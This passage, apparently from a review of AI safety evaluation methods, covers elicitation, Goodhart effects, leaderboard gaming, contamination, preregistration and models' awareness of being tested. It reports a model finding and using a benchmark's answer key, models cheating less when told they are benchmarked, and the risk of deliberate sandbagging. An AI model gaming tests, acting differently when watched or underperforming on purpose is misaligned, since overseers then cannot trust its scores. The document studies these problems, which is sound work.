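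Kaur suggests checking the test method on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. If testers can't elicit the capability from that model, failing to elicit it from a new one is weak evidence that the new one lacks it. They also need to know how often the method gets a harmful result from acceptable models. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is dangerous ninefold. Getting the same reduction from a fixed benchmark would take about 4,400 clean answers if the harm rate in question were 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns cut the odds less than eightfold. These rates are hypothetical, and Kaur found that almost no developer reports the real ones.

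The tasks may also differ from the ones that matter. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows only that the benchmark prompts don't resemble ordinary use. They may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attackers' messages to compare them with.

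### The assumptions behind a safety conclusion

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions a developer has to make to conclude that a model is safe because it failed certain tests. Three of these assumptions concern a model that already exists, and an exploratory study often doesn't need to settle them, depending on what it claims.

| Assumption | What goes wrong in a rule-out if it is false | When an exploratory study can leave it open |
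|---|---|---|
| The testers considered every relevant threat. | The model causes harm in a way that nobody tested. | When it makes no claim about the model's overall safety |
| A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task. | The model finds a route that doesn't need the tested skill. | When its conclusion is only about the test tasks |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability. | Someone with better prompts or tools succeeds where the testers failed. | When it reports a success, or describes performance under stated conditions |

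The elicitation assumption is less demanding for misuse than for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. To rule out misuse, testers only have to elicit more from the model than attackers could, and testers may have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. To rule out autonomous harm, testers have to elicit nearly everything the model can do, and it is unclear how they would know they had done so.

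Comparisons between models also depend on elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that if two teams test different models, each with its own best scaffold, part of the gap between the scores may come from the scaffolds. An exploratory study that compares two models doesn't need to establish how well either could do with the best possible scaffold, but it does need to establish whether their scaffolds were comparable.

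Google DeepMind's public argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals shows how the assumption about tasks can fail. DeepMind assumed that to cause such harm, a model would need both awareness of its situation and stealth equal to that of the best humans, and it tested Gemini for both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers found the need for such stealth unproven. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The loss didn't require stealth, and a model with access to a similar system might do as much damage with one bad change, so a low score on stealth doesn't rule out severe harm.

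The reviewers also wanted the rigor of the argument to match the severity of the hazard, as in other safety-critical industries. But they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it only as exploratory research. The stealth tests are useful as research even if the assumption is wrong, but the assumption needed much better support if DeepMind relied on the argument to deploy the model.

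A developer that wants to draw conclusions about its next model must also assume that a recognizable lesser ability will appear before the dangerous one, and that the gap between them will be long enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart think neither assumption can currently be rigorously justified. Researchers who are only plotting a trend don't need either assumption.

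*Declare and Justify* recommends running evaluations even when nobody can justify their assumptions, but not using them to argue that a model is safe. It also recommends that regulators stop development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. This is stricter than the cost rule, because a missing justification makes p less certain but doesn't always raise it above the threshold. For example, the developer of a small model that can barely write a working program probably doesn't need a complete list of threats before continuing.

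### How test conditions change a safety score

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much a safety score depends on the way testers run the model. The study used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, and four benchmarks. These covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

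- In ReAct, the model can reason and use simple tools in several rounds before it answers.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, works on each part separately and then combines the results.

Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and analyzed 60,112 answers. Across the four benchmarks, models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The rate fell by 7.3 percentage points with map-reduce, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The two smaller drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Each still means about one more unsafe answer for every 120 to 130 questions, which might matter a great deal if each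 unsafe answer could do serious harm.

Much of the map-reduce drop may have come from the test, because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the model usually didn't see the options while it worked on the separate parts. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing.

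The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer couldn't have predicted the effect on one of these models from the effect on the other.

In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Two sets of questions that don't measure safety served as comparisons.

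| Questions | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI (comparison) | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge (comparison) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The scoring also differed, with a program reading the chosen option in the multiple-choice version and a language model judging the open-ended answers. The gaps therefore combine the effects of format and scoring, and don't show that either version is more accurate.

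They are large enough to change a decision, though. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on the multiple-choice bias questions and 99.2% on the open-ended ones. A developer that required 95% would have rejected it on the multiple-choice version and accepted it on the open-ended one. The format also changed which model looked best, whereas the ImageNet classifiers kept nearly the same order on a new test. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form.

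The study has its own weaknesses. Gringras registered one set of questions as a sycophancy test, then realized they measured factual knowledge and added a different set. The format experiment wasn't preregistered. Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. The map-reduce drop was still 5.6 points with Opus 4.6 excluded. None of the benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities, which could be more or less sensitive to test conditions.

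Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. A combined score could therefore be almost useless or very reliable, and Gringras advises against basing a release on one. The same results are valuable as exploratory findings, because developers can use them to decide which test conditions to check.

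### Whether rough tests are good enough

Barnett and Thiergart argue, in their paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, that more testing of the current kind will never establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have found them all. They make a partial exception for misuse, where testers only need to outdo the attackers, but they thought the tests of 2024 didn't achieve that either.

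Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) accepts much of this diagnosis. It describes existing evaluations as spot checks and says that nobody can quantify "how hard we tried". But Apollo thinks more money, people and time could solve these problems, and expects companies to make high-stakes decisions in the meantime with whatever tests they have. Apollo builds evaluations, so it would presumably benefit from some of the funding it calls for, but that doesn't make it wrong about what companies will do.

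The disagreement is partly about what a test has to deliver. In *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a forum discussion, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo proposes a probabilistic forecast instead of a strict guarantee. Testers who had spent $1 million on elicitation would predict what ten or a hundred times as much effort could achieve. If the top of the 95% range crossed the threshold, the developer would treat the model differently. Another commenter points out that this works only if better elicitation brings predictable gains. If a new method sometimes makes a model ten times better, the range will be too wide to use. The commenter thought nobody yet knew whether the gains were predictable, and that collecting more data would settle it.

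A safety margin can make up for some of this uncertainty, as Karnofsky's buffer is meant to do, but the margin may have to be very wide. A developer worried about a model that could exploit 70% of the flaws in CyberSecEval 2 would have had to act when GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%.

Rough tests are therefore good enough for some decisions. If a model fails at even the easiest steps of an attack, a large error in its score probably won't change what the developer should do. If safeguards are cheap compared with the possible harm, the developer can add them without knowing exactly how capable the model is. The pessimists have a much stronger case when a developer wants to clear a highly capable model because it failed the tests, and so avoid an expensive response. The plausible values of p may then lie on both sides of C/(C + L), and running more of the same tests may not narrow the range. If the harm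 is too rare for any feasible benchmark to detect, Kaur recommends that developers acknowledge that they can't certify the model from clean results and disclose what other evidence they are relying on.

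## How developers and models adapt to a test that matters

A test can become less accurate once people act on its results. If a company's permission to release a model depends on a score, its staff have a reason to change the score without changing the property it is supposed to measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

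### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms behind the law. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but sees only an imperfect measure of it, and who accepts everything that scores above a threshold.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus random error, so the cases with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as good. A developer that trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the top scorer will probably overestimate how good it is. If half the variation in scores is luck, versions that score 4 points above the mean are on average only 2 points better than the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making, treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to handle, because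 a statistician can estimate the luck and subtract it.

In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes, like a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed. Similarly, short programming tasks may be a fair guide to research ability only when models are weak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model passed most of the company's thresholds on short research tasks, but none of the 16 employees surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

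Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so an automated grader may learn to reward length. A developer that selects for high grades then gets longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goals responds to the measure. A company might enter many versions of a model in a public ranking and publish only the best result. In principle, a model could also game a test by behaving well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. The 2022 paper on reward models says the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, but that later ones might manage them.

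### How developers adapt

#### Training towards the task

A developer can raise a score by training a model on the kind of task in the test, without ever using the test's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect on 56 language models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps. They fitted this equation to the scores:

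accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, r is the accuracy of guessing, and α is the slope. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems, and the newer models' advantage almost vanished. When they gave the practice only to copies of the older models, the copies beat the originals by about as much as the newer models had.

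The newer models seem to have been better at MMLU's style of multiple-choice question, and memorized answers probably don't explain the gap. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no apparent advantage in the usual format, but they gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's style.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It can still mislead a researcher comparing two ways of building models, because one may have included more practice. It also matters for rule-out tests, because many older models scored at chance before the practice and well above it afterwards. Giving models equal practice before testing makes comparisons fairer and improves elicitation, but suitable practice data may be expensive or may not exist.

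#### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers get into the training data. Anthropic suspects that contamination inflated Opus 4.6's score of 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a contamination check that compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of tests. The check covers identical passages, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning. A search for identical passages alone would miss a paraphrased question.

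A model with clean training data can still find test answers if it can search the web during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that search agents sometimes retrieve a page containing both the test question and its answer, and can copy the answer.

The harm from leaked test answers depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Leaked answers raise scores, so they can make a model look more useful than it is. When a test is meant to rule out a dangerous capability, higher scores lead to errors on the side of caution, because a model that fails despite having seen the answers is even less likely to have the capability. But more harmless models also pass, and the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the capability in them.

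#### Low scores from weak elicitation

A developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can stop looking for better prompts and tools, without tampering with the test.

According to the Opus 4.6 card, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance that Anthropic got with its standard one on a test of AI research. Another test measured whether the model could time rare harmful actions to avoid detection. Anthropic judged that it had clearly failed to draw out the model's ability on that test and had little confidence in the result. Anthropic disclosed both problems, so they aren't evidence that it wanted low scores. But an outsider who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether a model lacked an ability or its developer hadn't tried hard enough to draw it out. The people who decide when to stop trying often work for the company that would have to pay for the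 safeguards.

#### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. From January to March 2025, Google tested 10 private versions and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27.

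Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will be too high. Arena scores in the study had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high by luck.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. One pair of identical copies isn't enough to establish the average gain, but it shows that luck can move a model several places. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

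Companies that test more versions also collect more visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test that closely resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. They recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to, say, three private versions at a time.

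Taking the highest of many scores is cautious on a test for danger. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training, and its final assessment counted the scores achieved by any of them. A developer gaming such a test would instead report the version with the lowest score.

#### How a held-out test wears out

A developer can overfit to a held-out test without training on a single item, if it keeps using the scores to decide what to try next. Suppose the test has n items and the developer picks k models before seeing any scores. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one model's score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the k scores is that wrong is at most k times as large. To keep this chance constant as k grows, ε only has to grow like

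√((log k)/n)

This argument fails when each choice depends on earlier scores, because the later models are no longer independent of the test items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that such reuse can easily lead to overfitting. In the worst case, the error of ordinary reuse grows like

√(k/n)

With 1,000 items and 100 choices, the two formulas give about 0.07 and 0.32, leaving out constants.

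A developer that knows none of the answers can still raise its score if it can submit many times and see each result. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and the developer submits 100 sheets of random guesses. The best sheet will score about 54%. The developer can do better by reversing every sheet that scored below 50% and then taking the majority answer across all 100 sheets for each item. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test but still only 50% on new items.

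Few developers would do this on purpose, and ordinary use of a test can do much less damage than the worst case. Recht and colleagues found little sign of such damage on ImageNet.

Organizers can keep a test reliable for longer by revealing less about the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives an error bound for the Ladder that grows like the cube root of log(kn)/n, for k submissions and n test items. With 1,000 items, this is about 0.23 after 100 submissions and 0.25 after 10,000, again without constants. By then √(k/n) is above 3, which guarantees nothing. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, but that is usually the one a competition needs.

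A release gate can reveal even less. If the developer learns only that a model failed, and stops once one passes, it could have written down its whole sequence of attempts in advance. The error then grows like √((log k)/n) again. Exploratory work can't limit feedback this way, because a researcher needs to see which items the model got wrong and why.

### How models respond to a test

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions were unusually specific and guessed that they came from a benchmark. With the skill that the test was meant to measure, it then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

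In a version of the test that used several copies of the model, Anthropic's improved detection system flagged 11 more unintended solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

#### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. That rate can fall while the model gets better at recognizing tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 also recognized 45.5% of test conversations when shown one at a time, while Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5%.

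Researchers can also look for signs inside the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment in all of them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

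Recognition matters for a safety conclusion only if it changes behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

rate in tests − rate in ordinary use

Suppose a model deceives people in 5% of tests and the developer's limit is 10%. If the model deceives people 25% of the time in ordinary use, a differential of −20 percentage points, it has passed a test it should have failed. Averaging more runs doesn't solve the problem, because very different models can have the same average. If half the runs are in test-like settings, a model that behaves badly in all of those and never elsewhere has the same average as one that behaves badly half the time everywhere.

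This weakens some conclusions more than others. If a model does something in a test, it can do it, whatever it believed about the situation. An estimate of how often it will do so in ordinary use is less reliable, and a claim that the rate is below a threshold may be false. Exploratory studies often need only to show that a model can do something, while thresholds for bad behaviour depend on showing that the rate is low enough.

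#### Suppressing the internal signs

Anthropic tried to find out how Opus 4.6 would behave if it were less aware of being tested. It ran the model on pairs of prompts in which only one prompt indicated a test, then subtracted one set of internal activity from the other to get a direction associated with evaluation awareness. Anthropic then suppressed that direction while the model took several safety tests, and used unrelated directions as a control.

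One of the four directions Anthropic tried had a clear effect. When Anthropic suppressed it during automated audits of the model's behaviour, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with harmful requests. It misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5 normally does. It still almost never misbehaved in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

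The increase suggests that ordinary audits may underestimate how readily the model would help with misuse. But Anthropic points out that the model may recognize misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, in which case suppressing that suspicion would also weaken a useful safeguard. The method also worked only partly in the blackmail scenario, where it almost eliminated spoken awareness of the test but left internal signs of it fairly common.

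#### Which way the behaviour changes

Models may behave better in tests than in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an example from one programming environment that offered a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

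OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted the rate the opposite way.

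These results may be compatible, because peralice's added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. A model that misjudges the purpose of a safety test might fail it, even though it would handle the same situation correctly in use. Developers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming every safety score is too good.

Measurements of how often test awareness affects a model's choices are also hard to use if they don't show whether the effect is good or bad. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or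 by how much.

#### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose when it recognizes a test of dangerous capabilities, since a high score could bring restrictions. This form of sandbagging concerns developers most, because a test meant to rule out a capability works only if the model tries. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 test transcripts and a researcher review the suspicious ones, and found no explicit sandbagging. It also looked for tasks on which later snapshots did worse than earlier ones, and found eight among about 200. Refusals and other ordinary causes explained most of the eight, but Anthropic didn't fully understand two. It acknowledges that these checks could miss subtle sandbagging if the model never mentioned it.

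### Whether exploratory work is safer

Developers have less reason to distort an evaluation when no action depends on it. A team that wants to know why its model gives bad medical advice gains nothing from an inflated score. The team may later train the model against any problems the team finds, but that can only affect later results.

Low stakes protect exploratory evaluations, but the stakes can be high even when no formal rule depends on the result. No safety framework required Meta to reach a particular rank in Chatbot Arena, but a high rank brings publicity and customers. A published exploratory benchmark can therefore come under as much pressure as one tied to a formal threshold.

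The protection is weaker for models because a model usually cannot know whether its developer will act on a result. It can respond only to what it sees in the prompt and what it learned in training. An exploratory scenario may look more artificial than a required test. Anthropic calls its blackmail scenario one of its more unrealistic evaluations, and found very high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested in it. Signs of this awareness were also more common on SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary programming benchmark, than on the destructive-coding test.

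The stakes could still matter if a model had learned which tests lead to restrictions. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific evaluations from training data for this reason, but acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and needs to be tested with experiments.

### Comparing the defences

Most defences against adaptation work on only some of these problems.

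| Defence | Leaked answers | Repeated choices based on scores | Training towards the task | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret items | Prevents many leaks | Little help if the developer sees every score | No help | Little help |
| Fresh items | Helps until the items leak | Helps | No help | Little help if the format stays the same |
| Retiring a test | Removes known leaks | Starts the count again | Helps if the new task is different | Helps if the model knew the old test |
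| Outside testers | Help if they keep the items private | Help if they limit the number of runs | Help if they choose unexpected tasks | Some help, given enough time |

Keeping test questions secret protected Claude Opus 4.5's score on ARC-AGI-1, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) first stated that the only ARC-AGI-1 data used in training was the public training set. Anthropic then corrected this, because the training data had also drawn on the public test set. The reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set, so the model hadn't trained on those questions, though it had practised the task.

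Fresh test items have to differ from the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that a significant share of each month's prompts on Chatbot Arena repeated or closely resembled earlier ones, even though visitors can ask anything. New wording may also fail to hide a test from a capable model. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that editing the prompt becomes less effective in larger models, which rely less on format to recognize a test.

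Real requests are a promising source of new test items because they weren't written as tests. Anthropic took 9,000 past requests its staff had made to its coding tool, ran them again with Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. If the requests were independent and the checks caught every case, the 95% upper limit on the rate of sabotage for such requests would be about one in 3,000. But ordinary requests may seldom give a model a reason or an opportunity to commit sabotage.

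Developers sometimes have to retire a test even when nobody has cheated. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. A replacement gives scores room to rise again but breaks the comparison with older models, which matters more to a researcher following a trend than to a developer applying a fixed threshold.

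Outside testers may have less reason to want a particular result, but they need time and access. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research. It found none, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated the result. Apollo Research received two early versions, on January 24 and 26, 2026, shortly before the February release. The model's output referred to being in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial new experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

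## What to fix before testing and what to publish afterwards

Testers who have no wish to game a test can still mislead themselves by looking at the results in enough different ways. Suppose a researcher compares two versions of a model that behave identically, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there. If the researcher makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one shows a false difference is

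1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A reader who sees only the striking comparison can't know that it was one of 20.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Each of the 20 comparisons would then have to pass at 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false finding back to just under 5%. But the researcher has to know how many comparisons there were, and someone who rewords a prompt, reruns the test, drops a few odd answers and reruns it again may not have kept count.

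Repeated testing can also clear a dangerous model. Suppose a test catches dangerous models 95% of the time, and a developer unhappy with the result keeps changing the prompts or the grader until the model passes. With 20 independent attempts, a dangerous model has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Results from repeated tests of one model tend to be similar, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still rise with each attempt.

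Precommitment limits this freedom, because the testers choose the tasks, the scoring and the meaning of the results before they see any.

### How far a result depends on the tester's choices

To see how much such choices matter, Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to guess higher after hearing a high number. Vaccaro varied the model family, the standing instructions, how far the number was from a sensible answer, how the model received it, the question, and the treatment of outliers. Of the 2,430 resulting combinations, some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed anchoring and presented this as a robust finding, although most other combinations gave different results.

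Experiments on AI agents are unusually open to this kind of search because they are as cheap to rerun as benchmarks and give researchers as many choices as psychology studies do. Psychologists can't try every choice because recruiting people is slow and expensive, and a benchmark's questions and scoring are fixed.

Psychologists learned how much damage this can do when a large project in 2015 repeated experiments from their own field. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large. Many psychologists now preregister their studies by publishing a dated plan before collecting data. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies find smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also choose different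 hypotheses.

### What to fix and what to leave open

A developer can fix six things before a test. An exploratory study should leave most of them open, because its purpose is to find out which questions are worth asking. It should still report that they were open.

| Choice | Decision-triggering test | Exploratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fix the items, or a rule for drawing them. | Leave open, and report the tasks that the researchers tried and dropped. |
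| Elicitation budget | Fix the minimum staff time, computation, tools and number of attempts. | Leave open, and report how much effort each result took. |
| Scoring | Fix the rule, including how it treats refusals and unreadable answers. | Change it if necessary, but rescore the earlier answers too. |
| Threshold | Fix the score that counts as a sign of the capability. | Set none. |
| Reading | State what a result on each side of the threshold would mean, and what other evidence could override it. | Leave open, and label explanations suggested by the data as hypotheses. |
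| Who decides | Name the person or group. | Nobody needs to, but report who chose which results to publish. |

The scoring rule alone can determine the result. On the 60-question laboratory test, Astra scored below the 80% expert baseline if OpenAI gave no credit for refusals and above it if OpenAI counted them as correct. A developer that chose the rule after seeing both scores would in effect be choosing the result.

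For a test of dangerous capabilities, the elicitation budget should be a minimum. If the plan allows 200 hours and a tester finds a prompt that works after that, the model still has the ability, and the developer shouldn't ignore the result. In a comparison between two models, however, both need the same budget.

A document that otherwise triggers decisions can also leave some thresholds open. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also describes its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except for risks that involve AI self-improvement, so readers know not to treat the exploratory tiers as settled commitments.

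### A template for experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro's template adapts preregistration to AI. Researchers must give the exact version of the model, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. They must also give the settings, the token and retry limits, and every prompt word for word. For the main analysis, they must name the outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result. If another model grades the answers, they must include its version and instructions too.

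The researcher must also disclose the pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is often a normal part of experimental design, but readers need to know about the other fourteen so they can allow for the chance that the chosen prompt stood out by luck.

If researchers want to show that a finding holds across models or prompts, they list all the ones they will test beforehand and report every result. Positive results on three models named in advance are much better evidence than positive results on three picked from six after testing. Researchers can also register conditional plans, such as switching to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot is above 90%.

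Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from rerunning experiments until they get the result they want. Researchers who combine published studies have the same problem, because they can reanalyze existing papers endlessly at almost no cost, and they now widely endorse preregistration.

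Another objection is that a researcher could explore in secret and then register only the version that worked. The template relies on honest disclosure, and Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can lie. A dated record still makes lying riskier. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because it lets others reproduce the final experiment but not the failed versions before it.

Vaccaro also answers the worry that registration would discourage unexpected discoveries. Researchers may still explore and publish what they find, as long as they label it exploratory. They can then register a second study to check the unexpected finding.

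### Registering a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration works because the data doesn't exist when the researcher writes the plan. But with a language model, the researcher can run the whole experiment privately and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop the method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model that comes out.

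They tested the idea on two tasks whose right answers they knew. In one, models sorted 100 scientific peer reviews into human-written and AI-generated. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were AI-generated. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs.

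They then acted like a researcher who wants to find an effect, running each task with 11 configurations that varied the wording, the examples, the randomness of the answers and whether the model judged items one at a time or in batches. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

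Fourteen of the models were already available when Thomas and colleagues registered the method on March 25, 2026. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, the first model that qualified. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the most recent earlier model, six failed on Grok. Thomas and colleagues later ran five more models. Across all 20, hacks failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%).

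These rates are less impressive for the diaries, where many of the hacks were probably luck. A coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Of the 184 usable diary runs, 44 (24%) crossed the threshold. After a hack, the next model crossed it in 12 of 44 cases (27%), so searching for a good configuration gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next model, which is the purpose of the protocol. But a 27% chance of a false finding is still far too high, so researchers who use the protocol also need a large enough sample and a strict enough threshold. Thomas and colleagues point out that a 5% significance test would require 59%, and that they chose 53% to make small shifts visible.

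Some of the tuning did carry over on the reviews. Only 23 of 197 usable runs (12%) crossed the threshold, but after a hack, the next model crossed it in 6 of 23 cases (26%).

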